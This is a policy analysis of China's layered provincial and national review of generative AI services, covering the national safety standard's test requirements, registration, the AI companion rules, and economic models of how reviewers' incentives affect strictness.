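# How local and national review shape the strictness of AI safety approvals in China

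## How China tests and approves a generative AI service

In China, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service, such as a chatbot or an image generator, must complete a government procedure known as filing (*bei'an*). The provincial cyberspace office, which regulates the internet in the company's home province, receives the application and usually tests the model. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator, then reviews the case and decides. We call this kind of approval, with local testing followed by a national decision, "layered review."

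The national decision depends partly on the work of local officials, who belong to a system of government that rewards economic growth and punishes embarrassing failures. Officials may have a reason to let a doubtful model through if they want local AI companies to prosper, but fear of a scandal gives them a reason to hold it back, or at least to assemble paperwork that would excuse them later. How strict the first test is, meaning how likely it is to catch an unsafe model, therefore depends on incentives as much as on technical method. Assessing this has to start with the procedure itself, which is less settled than it appears in the official texts.

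### The legal basis

The main rules are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), in English the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The agency issued them with the agreement of six other national bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

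Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under an earlier set of rules, written in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. The translation comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 study of the procedure by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Regulators read the quoted phrase broadly. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, found that in practice it covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users.

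Article 17 does not mention provincial testing or official approval before launch. The 2022 rules it refers to allowed companies to file within ten working days of starting a service, so filing worked as a record of the service rather than a permit to launch it. The testing developed through practice. Chinese lawyers who guide companies through the process told Bit Wise in interviews between April and June 2024 that two systems were running side by side. The older one, algorithm filing, takes place online and is largely a formality. The newer one applies to large generative models and involves repeated testing by the authorities. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer said. Two years later, Pi and colleagues still found no explicit legal basis for the rounds of consultation and testing that companies go through with local CAC offices.

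Only the newer system, the filing proper, involves layered review. This distinction matters when reading statistics because the older register is far larger, with 5,822 algorithms in November 2025.

### One application, step by step

The clearest official description of the newer system is an undated guide for companies from the government of Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province. The guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out six steps.

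1. The company notifies the provincial cyberspace office and obtains a filing form.
2. It prepares its materials according to the form and the official assessment points.
3. It assesses the model internally, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the papers and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the papers and runs a technical safety test. If the model passes, the office sends the case up to the CAC. If it does not, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model, following the office's feedback, and submits again.
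6. The CAC reviews the papers a second time and conducts a technical review. If the case passes, the company receives a filing number. If it fails, the company has to begin the filing again.

The papers include a safety assessment report, the user service agreement, a privacy policy, the rules for workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The test accounts come in two kinds. A commercial chatbot normally has filters that screen what users type and what the model returns. One kind of account has these filters switched on, so the tester sees what a customer would see. The other has them switched off, so the tester can find bad behavior by the model that good filters would hide.

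The guide uses the word "test" for what the province does and "review" for what the CAC does. This suggests that the province does most of the hands-on examination, though national officials may also question the model themselves. A company that fails at the provincial level corrects the fault and resubmits to the same office, whereas one that fails at the national level starts over. Applicants therefore have good reason to want problems found early, provided that the provincial office explains what they are.

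Companies do not always receive such explanations. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company failed its first test for reasons that were not very clear, and had to ask other companies what to change. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The company passed on its second attempt, and the process took months. The linguistics blog Language Log reproduces the passage and much of the newspaper's report in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

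Formal rejection seems to be rare. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that a company cannot really fail, because if it does not pass, it adjusts its model and tries again, though some may repeat this process for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell what share of applications fail, at which level, or why.

### Whether provincial offices test or only forward papers

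The Guangzhou guide clearly states that the provincial office tests the model. Among the people Bit Wise interviewed, some said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that they only pass documents on to the CAC. Bit Wise suggested, as speculation, that practice may differ by province, in which case the accounts could both be true. Some of the lawyers also said that the regulator had contracted the tests out to third-party agencies, which Bit Wise could not identify.

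The Financial Times report, by Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu, appeared on 17 July 2024, shortly after those interviews. It described a mandatory review in which officials put batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping, to the models of ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and other companies. The Hangzhou employee said a "special team" from the CAC conducted the audit in the company's conference room. The passages that Language Log quotes do not make clear whether this team came from Beijing or from the provincial office, and people in the industry may well use the name CAC for both. A summary carried by NBC Chicago, however, attributes the testing to local CAC officials.

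The evidence suggests that local offices test services themselves. The Guangzhou guide is an official document, and Pi and colleagues, who wrote after the lawyers spoke, also describe companies going through tests with local offices. The claim that provinces only forward papers comes from some of Bit Wise's sources, who were describing a procedure that was changing from month to month. Still, a guide from one province is not evidence of what happens in the others, and an office could meet a written duty to test with a very light test. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can in practice verify everything companies submit. It is also unknown how often provincial officials question the model themselves and how often contractors do.

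### What the national standard requires

No official document discloses the questions that officials put to a model, but a national standard sets out what companies have to prepare for. GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), in English "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", took effect on 1 November 2025. According to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation. Its drafters included state institutes, universities, and companies that have to meet the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

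The letters GB/T mean that the standard is recommended, so companies can in principle ignore it. According to Pi and colleagues, it serves in practice as the benchmark for filing a large model.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
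|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, breach of privacy, defamation | 20 |
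| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern the first two groups, which suggests that these groups are the priority. The company may distribute the rest of the bank as it likes and should update the bank at least once a month.

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people judge the model's answers. They also draw at least 1,000 for automatic checking, by keyword matching or by classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories). In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's answers before any filtering, which explains why a regulator would ask for an unfiltered account. A sample of 1,000 may contain up to 100 unsafe answers, which is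 less lenient than it sounds because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers and the public would use the model with its filters on.

A company could easily reach 90% by training its model to refuse anything sensitive, so the standard adds two refusal tests. Each has its own bank of at least 500 questions, from which testers draw at least 300. The first test uses questions the model should refuse, covering the 17 political and discrimination risks, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The second uses questions the model should answer on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system and history, ethnic groups, religious and other beliefs, revolutionary martyrs, gender, age and health, and the model may refuse at most 5% of them.

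Under the 2025 standard, the 5% limit on refusals applies only to the bank of questions that a model should answer. Press accounts have been unclear on this point. In 2024 the Financial Times wrote, of an earlier version of these requirements, that models should not reject more than 5% of the questions put to them.

All of these pass marks are averages, and the standard sets no minimum score for any single risk. Suppose a model fails every question about one political risk, and the company's banks contain only the minimum number of questions about it. The model would fail 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank (2.5%) and 20 of the 500 in the refusal bank (4%), so it could be expected to pass both tests if it did well on everything else. Officials would presumably notice a political failure, because they ask questions of their own. There is less reason to expect them to notice a failure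 on a risk such as the disclosure of trade secrets, which receives 20 questions in the main bank and none in the refusal bank.

The legal weight of the figures varies too. The 90% mark is in the body of the standard, which also requires models to refuse plainly extreme questions and answer all others. The refusal percentages, sample sizes and question bank sizes appear only in an appendix marked as reference material, as does the advice to keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and refresh it weekly. The standard also bars companies from training on a source if more than 5% of the material sampled from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Later versions of a model face lighter requirements than the first. After an important update, the standard calls for the company to organise another assessment itself and does not mention a new official test.

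Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The Center said it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models.

The main safety concern in this procedure is control of content, according to all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to. The list of 31 risks supports this, as it has no separate entry for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its operators' control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current Chinese rules mainly target content and security harms and do much less to prevent catastrophes. A provincial office could therefore apply the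 standard rigorously and still miss catastrophic risks.

### Registration, the local route

Many companies do not train a model but build an application that sends users' requests to a model someone else has already filed. The law offers them a lighter procedure called registration (*dengji*). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November 2026, states that local cyberspace offices handle registration. Applicants do not have to submit a safety assessment report, according to the Guangzhou government, and they receive an "online number" instead of a filing number.

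The Guangzhou guide prints one six-step flow for both procedures, ending with the CAC, but the CAC's notice treats the two separately. The notice is the better authority here because it comes from the national regulator. Pi and colleagues also describe registration as a streamlined process, mainly for keeping records, with no substantive approval beforehand.

The lighter route presumably exists because the underlying model has already passed both levels of review. But an application can use an approved model in ways the original testers never considered, and the local office is the only official check on those uses before launch.

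By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, up from 190 models in August 2024, and 955 applications had completed registration. Registration is now growing faster than filing, with the CAC counting 224 new registrations and 133 new filings in September and October 2026. In 2024 one of Bit Wise's lawyers reported that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications and was thinking of reserving the thorough procedure for a smaller number of high-risk models. Registration also reduces the CAC's workload, whether or not the CAC designed it for that purpose. It leaves a growing share of new services to local offices, and some local governments subsidise companies that complete these procedures.

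### A further provincial review for AI companions

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI companions, such as virtual partners, friends and relatives, that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. An earlier draft covered human-like AI in general, but the final version exempts customer service and study assistants, among others. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes this change as one of several concessions to industry.

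The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2026 interim rules on human-like AI interaction services give provincial cyberspace offices a further review. Article 22 requires a provider to assess the safety of its service and send the report to the provincial office, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*). A provider must do this when it launches a companion service or adds companion functions, when new technology substantially changes the service, when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when the service may pose a risk to national security or the public interest. The provincial office can also order an assessment on its own initiative.

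Article 27 requires the provincial office to review these reports every year and check the facts behind them. If a provider has not carried out its assessment as the rules require, the office must order it to complete a new one by a set date, and may inspect its premises if it considers this necessary. The yearly review is based on documents that the provider itself writes. Neither article sets a pass mark or requires the office to question the model directly or send the result to Beijing for a decision.

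Services must still file in addition to undergoing the review. For example, the CAC counted one human-like interactive service among the new filings of September and October 2026. It is hard to tell so far how provincial offices will use their new power, because the rules have been in force for less than a year and several of the largest services withdrew at the start. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that Tencent closed the companion feature of its Yuanbao app on 30 June. Alibaba ended Qianwen's companion feature on the day the rules took effect, and ByteDance began moving users from Doubao, an app with roughly 345 million monthly users, to a separate companion app called Maoxiang.

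## What strict testing means when two offices review in turn

A provincial office and the CAC can both complete every step of a filing and still let an unsafe model through. How often this happens depends on how strict each office's test is and whether the two offices make the same mistakes. A test's strictness is its chance of catching an unsafe model, which depends on the tester's effort, the range of risks the test covers, and the pass mark. An official's incentives can affect each of these differently. For example, an official who fears a political scandal may test a model for days on Party history but never on trade secrets.

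### Effort, range and pass mark

Effort matters because the result of a short test depends heavily on luck. Suppose a model is acceptable if no more than 10% of its answers to test questions are unsafe, and the pass mark is 90% safe answers, as in the national standard. A model that gives unsafe answers 12% of the time should fail, but it has a 44% chance of passing if the tester asks 50 questions and about a 3% chance if the tester asks 1,000. The longer test is also fairer to good models. A model that gives unsafe answers 8% of the time should pass, but it would fail the short test 21% of the time and the long test about 1% of the time.

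Raising the pass mark alone reduces false approvals (letting an unsafe product through) but increases false rejections (blocking a safe one). If the tester still asks 50 questions but requires 95% safe answers, the bad model's chance of passing falls from 44% to 5%, while the good model's chance of failing rises from 21% to 77%. More effort reduces both kinds of error.

Researchers who study decisions in organisations describe review with a screening function, a curve that shows the chance of approval at each level of quality. A perfect reviewer would reject everything below the required quality and approve everything above it, so the curve would be a single step. Real reviewers have only a noisy impression of quality, as *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) explains, so their curves rise gradually. More effort makes the curve steeper, and a higher pass mark moves it to the right.

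Neither change helps with a risk that the test leaves out, as the national standard leaves out biological weapons. The share of unsafe models an office catches is the range of its test multiplied by the effect of its effort. If the test covers the faults of seven in eight unsafe models, and the office catches four in five of those, it catches 70% of all unsafe models.

### Adding a second test

Suppose the provincial office and the CAC each catch 70% of unsafe models. This figure is illustrative, since the authorities publish no catch rates. If the two offices' mistakes are independent, the provincial office misses 30% of unsafe models and the CAC misses 30% of those, so 9% get through. If both offices run the same tests and miss the same models, 30% get through and the second review only delays approval.

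Real pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that both offices question the model independently but work from the same list of risks, which leaves out the faults of 12.5% of unsafe models. Both offices will miss those models, however thorough they are. Another 3.5% have faults that the list covers but that both offices miss, so 16% of unsafe models are approved in total. A third office with the same list would only reduce this to 13.2%, and no number of further offices could bring it below 12.5%. Reviewers at the two levels in China probably share gaps like this, because the same national standard supports filing at both. A second office would therefore help more by using a different list than by having more staff.

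A second review can also let more unsafe models through. If each office checks less carefully because the other exists, and each catches only 40% of unsafe models, then 36% get through (60% of 60%). One careful office that catches 70% would let through only 30%. Two independent offices will do better than that if each catches more than about 45%.

A second review also blocks more safe models. If the two offices each wrongly reject 10% of safe models, independently of each other, 81% pass both tests and 19% are blocked.

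*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) describes the general form of this trade-off by comparing two ways to organize reviewers who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve a project, even if another has rejected it. Hierarchies reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones. Layered review is a hierarchy, because a model needs approval from both the province and the CAC. The table applies the illustrative figures to both arrangements.

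| Arrangement | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One office | 30% | 10% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 9% | 19% |
| Both must approve, same gap in the list of risks | 16% | 19% |
| Both must approve, identical errors | 30% | 10% |
| Both must approve, each catches only 40% | 36% | 19% |
| Either may approve, independent errors | 51% | 1% |

In a hierarchy, a project's chance of passing is the product of each reviewer's chance of approving it. Requiring both offices to approve shifts the screening function to the right, so two offices with moderate pass marks act like one office with a higher mark. A province could therefore look lenient when judged alone and still belong to a strict system. But this assumes, as Sah and Stiglitz did, that reviewers' errors are independent. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a recent extension of their model, adds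 shared biases. That version is more realistic for layered review, since officials at both levels work from the same standard and political instructions.

### When the second test is worth its cost

Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how many models are unsafe. If 10 of 100 applications are unsafe, one office would approve 3 unsafe models and 81 safe ones, while two independent offices would approve about 1 and 73. The second office stops about two more unsafe models and blocks about eight more safe ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) restates the problem with a separate weight for each kind of error. On that approach, the second office is worthwhile here only if a false approval does at least about four times as much damage as a false rejection. Sah and Stiglitz's follow-up, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*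 (1988), also includes the cost of reviewing when it calculates the best number of reviewers.

In China the damage from a false rejection is mostly delay, because a company whose model fails can usually adjust it and try again. A second review therefore does less harm than the figures above suggest. But repeated attempts also give an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a company submits the same unsafe model to the provincial office three times, changing nothing, and gets fresh questions each time. Its chance of getting past an office with a 70% catch rate rises from 30% to 66%. Even if the CAC then also catches 70%, about 20% of such models get through both reviews, compared with 9% when the company has only one attempt at each. This is a worst case, as the office expects the company to fix the fault. But a company that learns which questions its model failed may fix only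 those answers.

A second review can do harm for another reason if officials have decided in advance how many cases to approve. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022), in *Dynamic screening*, give the example of a government that can offer preventive treatment to only 5% of a population and wants to reach the people at highest risk. At first it uses one rough test. Then it adds a second test that is 20% more accurate, and gives it to the 10% who scored highest on the first. The average risk of the people it selects goes down, because the first test now lets through twice as many people, and errors in the second test allow some people to be chosen whom the first test alone would have excluded.

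The effect depends on the quota being small. If the government can treat more than about 70% of people, the two-stage process in this example does better than the single test. Lagziel and Lehrer also prove that a process with very many stages approaches perfect selection. Since few Chinese AI filings seem to end in outright rejection, the large-quota case, where two stages do better, is probably the relevant one.

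### How one reviewer can weaken another

The analysis so far treats each office's catch rate as fixed, but officials may change how hard they work when they know that someone else will check.

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier studies of duplicate agencies treated the agencies' actions as fixed, and built a model in which agencies choose how to act. A political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies, which may want something different from the leader, choose their own policies or levels of effort. Duplication can help a leader whose agencies all have other aims. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants. The agencies may then leave the work to one another, and several can achieve less than one would alone. Duplication can also be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away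 from an agency.

The CAC probably shares the aims of China's national leaders more closely than provincial offices do. If so, layered review resembles Ting's less promising case, because a province can leave the difficult work to the CAC, expecting the CAC to do it anyway. But Ting's agencies duplicate a task, while a provincial office and the CAC may test partly different things, which would limit how much either can rely on the other.

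*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005), by an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, uses a short model to show when checkers relax enough to cancel the benefit of having a second one. In the model, several people guard a system against errors. If they all miss an error, the system fails and they are all punished in full. Looking harder takes effort, so each person weighs that effort against the punishment it is likely to prevent. Extra care by one checker makes a difference only when everyone else has missed the error. If a colleague misses 60% of errors, extra care is worth only 60% of what it would be worth to someone working alone. Cheng proves that each additional checker therefore lowers everyone's effort.

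Whether adding checkers makes the group less reliable depends on how quickly extra care gets easier as people relax. Suppose a checker's miss rate doubles. If the effort needed for a small improvement then drops by more than half, improvement is so easy that nobody relaxes very far, and the larger group remains more reliable. If that effort drops by less than half, adding checkers makes failure more likely. This happens with the offices that relax from catching 70% to catching 40%. Their miss rate doubles from 30% to 60%, but the value of extra care, which in equilibrium equals the effort it takes, drops by only 40%.

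In Cheng's model, people relax even though each faces the full punishment. If they could also divide the blame, they would have another reason to relax.

Laboratory evidence is more encouraging than this theory. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked volunteers to search 320 simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E, hidden in visual noise. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. In the first experiment, the second inspectors could not see what the first had found, and neither the first nor the second inspectors reduced their effort. People working alone found about 40% of the targets. Pairs found 71%, somewhat more than the roughly 64% expected from two people working independently at the solo rate. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 against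 1.6 for people working alone, as expected when two people's false alarms are combined.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed were their partner's, but Cymek had scripted them to be accurate for the first three-quarters of the images and then to miss every target. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their work. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from the second inspectors' time. In the final quarter, pairs still found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for people alone.

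These results suggest that concern about layered review may belong with the CAC rather than the provincial offices. Cymek's second inspectors worked less than their partners after seeing evidence that the first had done well. The CAC is in a similar position because it knows that every case it receives has already passed a provincial test. An earlier study that Cymek describes found a much larger drop in effort among second inspectors who were also doing other tasks, and the CAC was reportedly struggling with its workload in 2024. However, the volunteers were looking for letters, with no careers at stake and no local companies to protect, so the experiments cannot establish how officials behave.

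Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines, but the evidence for this practice is weaker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses follow the rule. They note that research has not yet established that double-checking reduces medication errors. Many studies count a check as done if there is a record of it, although the second nurse may only have confirmed what the first one said. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the practice can shift responsibility between the two checkers and make each of them less attentive. Similarly, two official stamps on a file are weak evidence that both offices tested carefully.

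### How a second review can strengthen the first

The first inspectors in Cymek's study did not put in less effort when they knew that a partner would see their marks. If anything, they spent longer on each image than people working alone, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Being checked can therefore make people more careful as well as less careful, particularly if the checker can tell who made a mistake and the mistake has consequences.

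The effect of a review depends partly on what the reviewer can see. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency that writes regulations and an overseer that can only veto them. The overseer can observe some of the agency's effort but not all of it. In the model, this oversight can improve the regulations, but it also leads the agency to put too much effort into the work the overseer can see and too little into the rest.

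A provincial office that answers to the CAC may face a similar temptation. The CAC can easily check whether a safety report is complete and the forms are in order, but it is harder to tell whether the tester spent an afternoon trying to trick the model or stopped at the first refusal. If the CAC mainly reads paperwork, the province has a reason to produce good paperwork, and testing may become a formality. If the CAC also questions the model and compares its results with the province's, it can see how carefully the province tested, and testers gain more from being careful.

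### A rule for the local official

The same incentives can be written as a simple rule. Imagine a provincial official who has to decide whether to pass a model and send it to Beijing. Approval brings the official some benefit, B, such as credit for helping a local company. It also carries a chance, q, that the model will later fail in a way that superiors can trace to the approval. If this happens, the official bears a share, s, of the blame. L is the career loss for someone who bears all of it. An official who cares only about these things approves the model when

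B > q × s × L.

The highest risk that the official will accept is therefore B divided by s × L. The numbers here are illustrative, and only their proportions matter. Let B be 1 and L be 20, so the loss from taking the whole blame for a failure is 20 times the benefit of an approval. If the official would bear half of the blame (s = 0.5), he or she will accept up to a 10% chance of a traceable failure. If others take most of the blame and s falls to 0.2, the limit rises to 25%. If s stays at 0.5 but L rises to 200, because the failure would end the official's career, the limit falls to 1%.

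A review by the CAC can make the local official less strict in two ways. It lowers s, because a national agency has also approved the model, and it lowers q, because the CAC may stop a bad model before the public sees it. For example, an official who accepts at most a 10% chance of a traceable failure would refuse a model with a 30% chance if the province made the final decision. If the CAC stops 70% of the models that would fail this way, the chance falls to 9%, and the same official approves the model.

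Punishing the province for failed re-tests reverses this. Suppose that only one in five unsafe models would ever cause a failure that superiors could trace, and that the official would lose 10 (half of 20) from such a failure. Without national review, the official would lose 2 on average by approving an unsafe model. With a CAC review that catches 70% of unsafe models and no penalty for the province, the average loss drops to 0.6. An approval is worth 1, so the official would gain by passing even a model known to be unsafe.

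If there is also a penalty, P, each time the CAC catches an unsafe model that the province has passed, the average loss from passing an unsafe model becomes 0.6 + 0.7 × P. If P is 2, the average loss is back to 2 and the national review no longer weakens the local one. If P is 5, the average loss is 4.1, and the official will pass a model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below about 24%, compared with 50% without the national review. The penalty can be much smaller than the loss from a public failure and still keep the local review strict, because re-tests in this example find most unsafe models and public failures reveal few of them.

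It is unclear whether a Chinese provincial office pays any such price when a model it has passed fails in Beijing.

The rule leaves out the penalty an official may face for rejecting a safe model. A local company may complain to the city government, lose investors or move elsewhere, and the official may get the blame for this too. If the penalty for a rejection is 1, approval is in effect worth 2, and the tolerated risk in the first example doubles from 10% to 20%. A fuller version would also allow for the chance that the rejected model was unsafe, in which case the official might earn some credit for rejecting it.

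It also treats q as already known to the official. In practice, the official learns about the risk by testing, which takes time and may reveal a fault that is awkward to have on record. An official who would rather not know can run a light test and truthfully report that it found nothing. Officials can also ask for another document, delay, or consult a superior instead of immediately approving or rejecting the model. These steps may reduce their share of the blame without making the model safer.

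Finally, q is the chance of a failure that somebody traces to the official, which can differ greatly from the chance of harm. A chatbot that insults a national leader may cause little harm, but a screenshot is enough to identify the model and the office that passed it. A model that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice may do far more harm without ever leading to an inquiry. An official who followed the rule exactly would be strict about such insults but lax about the medical advice.

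## Promotion incentives, and the evidence from pollution control

How much a local official gains by approving a doubtful model, or loses if it fails, depends heavily on how superiors decide promotions. Superiors in modern China are usually said to reward economic growth. If so, leaders who want more AI companies in their province have a reason to prefer light testing. In the 2000s, however, the central government began to judge local leaders partly on pollution. Economists' studies of the effects show when career incentives make local officials strict.

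### The promotion tournament

Researchers call the theory that Chinese local leaders compete for promotion on measured results the promotion tournament. The economist Zhou Li-an developed it in the 2000s. Mei Ciqi and Zhai Xiaozhen (2018), in *“政绩出官”可持续吗?*, a review of the dispute over the theory, explain that the tournament is supposed to solve a problem of delegation. The central government cannot watch what every province and city does. It can offer promotion to the leaders who deliver results, and leave them to work out how. The argument has four premises:

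1. Superiors control local leaders' careers.
2. Superiors can measure the results they want.
3. Measured results decide who gets promoted.
4. Local leaders therefore shift their effort toward those results.

Few dispute that higher levels of government, rather than local voters, control local leaders' careers. Each level handles appointments for the level just below it, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rural-Urban Inequality in Pollution Control in China*. The central government's influence therefore passes down through the provinces to the prefectures (mostly cities with their surrounding counties) and then to the counties.

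Growth suits a promotion tournament because GDP is a single number that superiors can compare across places, although local officials help produce the figures and sometimes inflate them. Safety is harder to measure because it has no equivalent number. The most disputed question, however, is whether good results actually lead to promotion.

### Whether growth wins promotion

Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, followed the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to win promotion and less likely to lose their posts. This finding became the standard evidence for the tournament model of promotion.

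Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) came to the opposite conclusion in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*. They studied who rose within the Central Committee, the body of senior officials that a party congress elects, and found "no evidence that strong growth performance was rewarded" (quoted in The American Prospect, 2012). Ties to top leaders' factions mattered instead.

The two studies differ partly because they measure different things. Li and Zhou looked at whether provincial leaders were promoted or left office, while Shih and colleagues looked at rank within the national elite. A link between growth and promotion is also hard to interpret, because party leaders may send people they already favor to provinces that are about to do well.

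Economic growth may also improve a leader's chances of promotion more when the leader has political connections. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found in *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China* that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted between 1993 and 2009, and that the link was stronger for those who had once worked in the same branch of government as a top politician.

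*Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan 2018) offers another way to reconcile the findings. It finds that economic performance counts for more in promotions at lower levels of government than at higher ones. Its explanation is that the party's leaders want growth but do not want to promote potential rivals, and a successful provincial leader may threaten them in a way that a successful county leader does not.

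Mei and Zhai think the negative findings could refute the simple form of the theory. If economic results are not the main criterion for promotion, competition between places for growth must have some other cause. They also cite evidence that the tournament's intensity varies by region as well as by level, and conclude that there is no single, uniform tournament.

The evidence that growth wins promotion is weakest at the provincial level, which is where AI is tested. The mayor of a city with a promising AI company may have a stronger career motive for seeing it approved than the provincial leaders whose office tests it. In that case, pressure for lax testing would come from cities lobbying the provincial office.

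It is less clear how much growth counts toward promotion today. Li and Zhou's data end in 1995 and those of Jia and colleagues in 2009, and Shih and colleagues published their findings eight months before Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012. Recent research offers more evidence on other criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that officials with worse environmental records were less likely to be promoted when the central government put more emphasis on environmental goals. So superiors can change which results they reward. This does not establish how much weight growth has lost, and it is unsafe to assume either that it still decides careers or that it no longer matters.

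### The multitasking problem

Even where results do decide promotion, the results that superiors measure may leave out much of what they want. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the case of a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer ties pay to the measured duties, the worker may neglect the others. For example, teachers who are paid according to their students' test scores may spend less time on anything the tests don't cover.

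A small version of their model shows when this happens. Suppose an official puts effort e₁ into a measured duty and e₂ into an unmeasured one. The official cares somewhat about both, which makes each unit of effort worth 1, and superiors add a reward, r, for each unit of effort on the measured duty. The official chooses the two efforts that maximize

(1 + r) × e₁ + e₂ − ½e₁² − ½e₂² − c × e₁ × e₂.

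The subtracted terms represent the burden of the work, and c describes how the duties affect each other. If they compete for the same staff and time, c is positive, because work on one makes work on the other harder.

If c is 0.5 and there is no reward, the official puts 0.67 into each duty. A reward of 0.5 raises effort on the measured duty to 1.33 and cuts effort on the unmeasured one to 0.33. A reward of 1 raises the first to 2 and cuts the second to zero. Total effort is now higher than it was without a reward, and a superior who looks only at the measured duty would see a great success.

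The neglect disappears if the duties do not compete. When c is zero, effort on the unmeasured duty stays at 1 whatever the reward for the measured one. When c is negative, so that work on one duty makes the other easier, rewarding the measured duty improves both. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure an important duty may do better to weaken the rewards for the duties it can measure. Whether that advice applies to local officials depends on whether their duties compete, and China's rivers provide a good test.

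### Enforcement around the water monitors

A river monitoring station measures only the water that flows past it, so it can detect pollution from a factory two kilometers upstream but not from one two kilometers downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) uses this difference to test whether local officials were trying to reduce pollution throughout the river or only the pollution that stations could detect.

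China built its national network of water monitoring stations in the 1990s, mainly for scientific purposes, and chose the sites largely for the depth, speed and width of the water. In 2003 the environment ministry set explicit water quality targets for the stations under central control. Provincial governors passed pollution targets down to prefecture and county leaders and made meeting them an important criterion for promotion.

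He and colleagues studied firms near 161 stations between 2000 and 2007, using production data on 17,726 industrial firms and, from a separate survey, emissions data on 9,797 large polluters. They estimated how productivity and emissions changed with distance from a station and measured the jump at the station itself. Firms just upstream and just downstream were similar before 2003, so a jump afterwards probably results from stricter enforcement on one side.

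Polluters just upstream emitted between 52% and 57% less chemical oxygen demand (COD), a standard measure of organic pollution in water, than those just downstream. They also produced at least 24% less from the same labor and capital. Upstream firms had on average one more wastewater treatment system, which costs money without adding to output, and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year.

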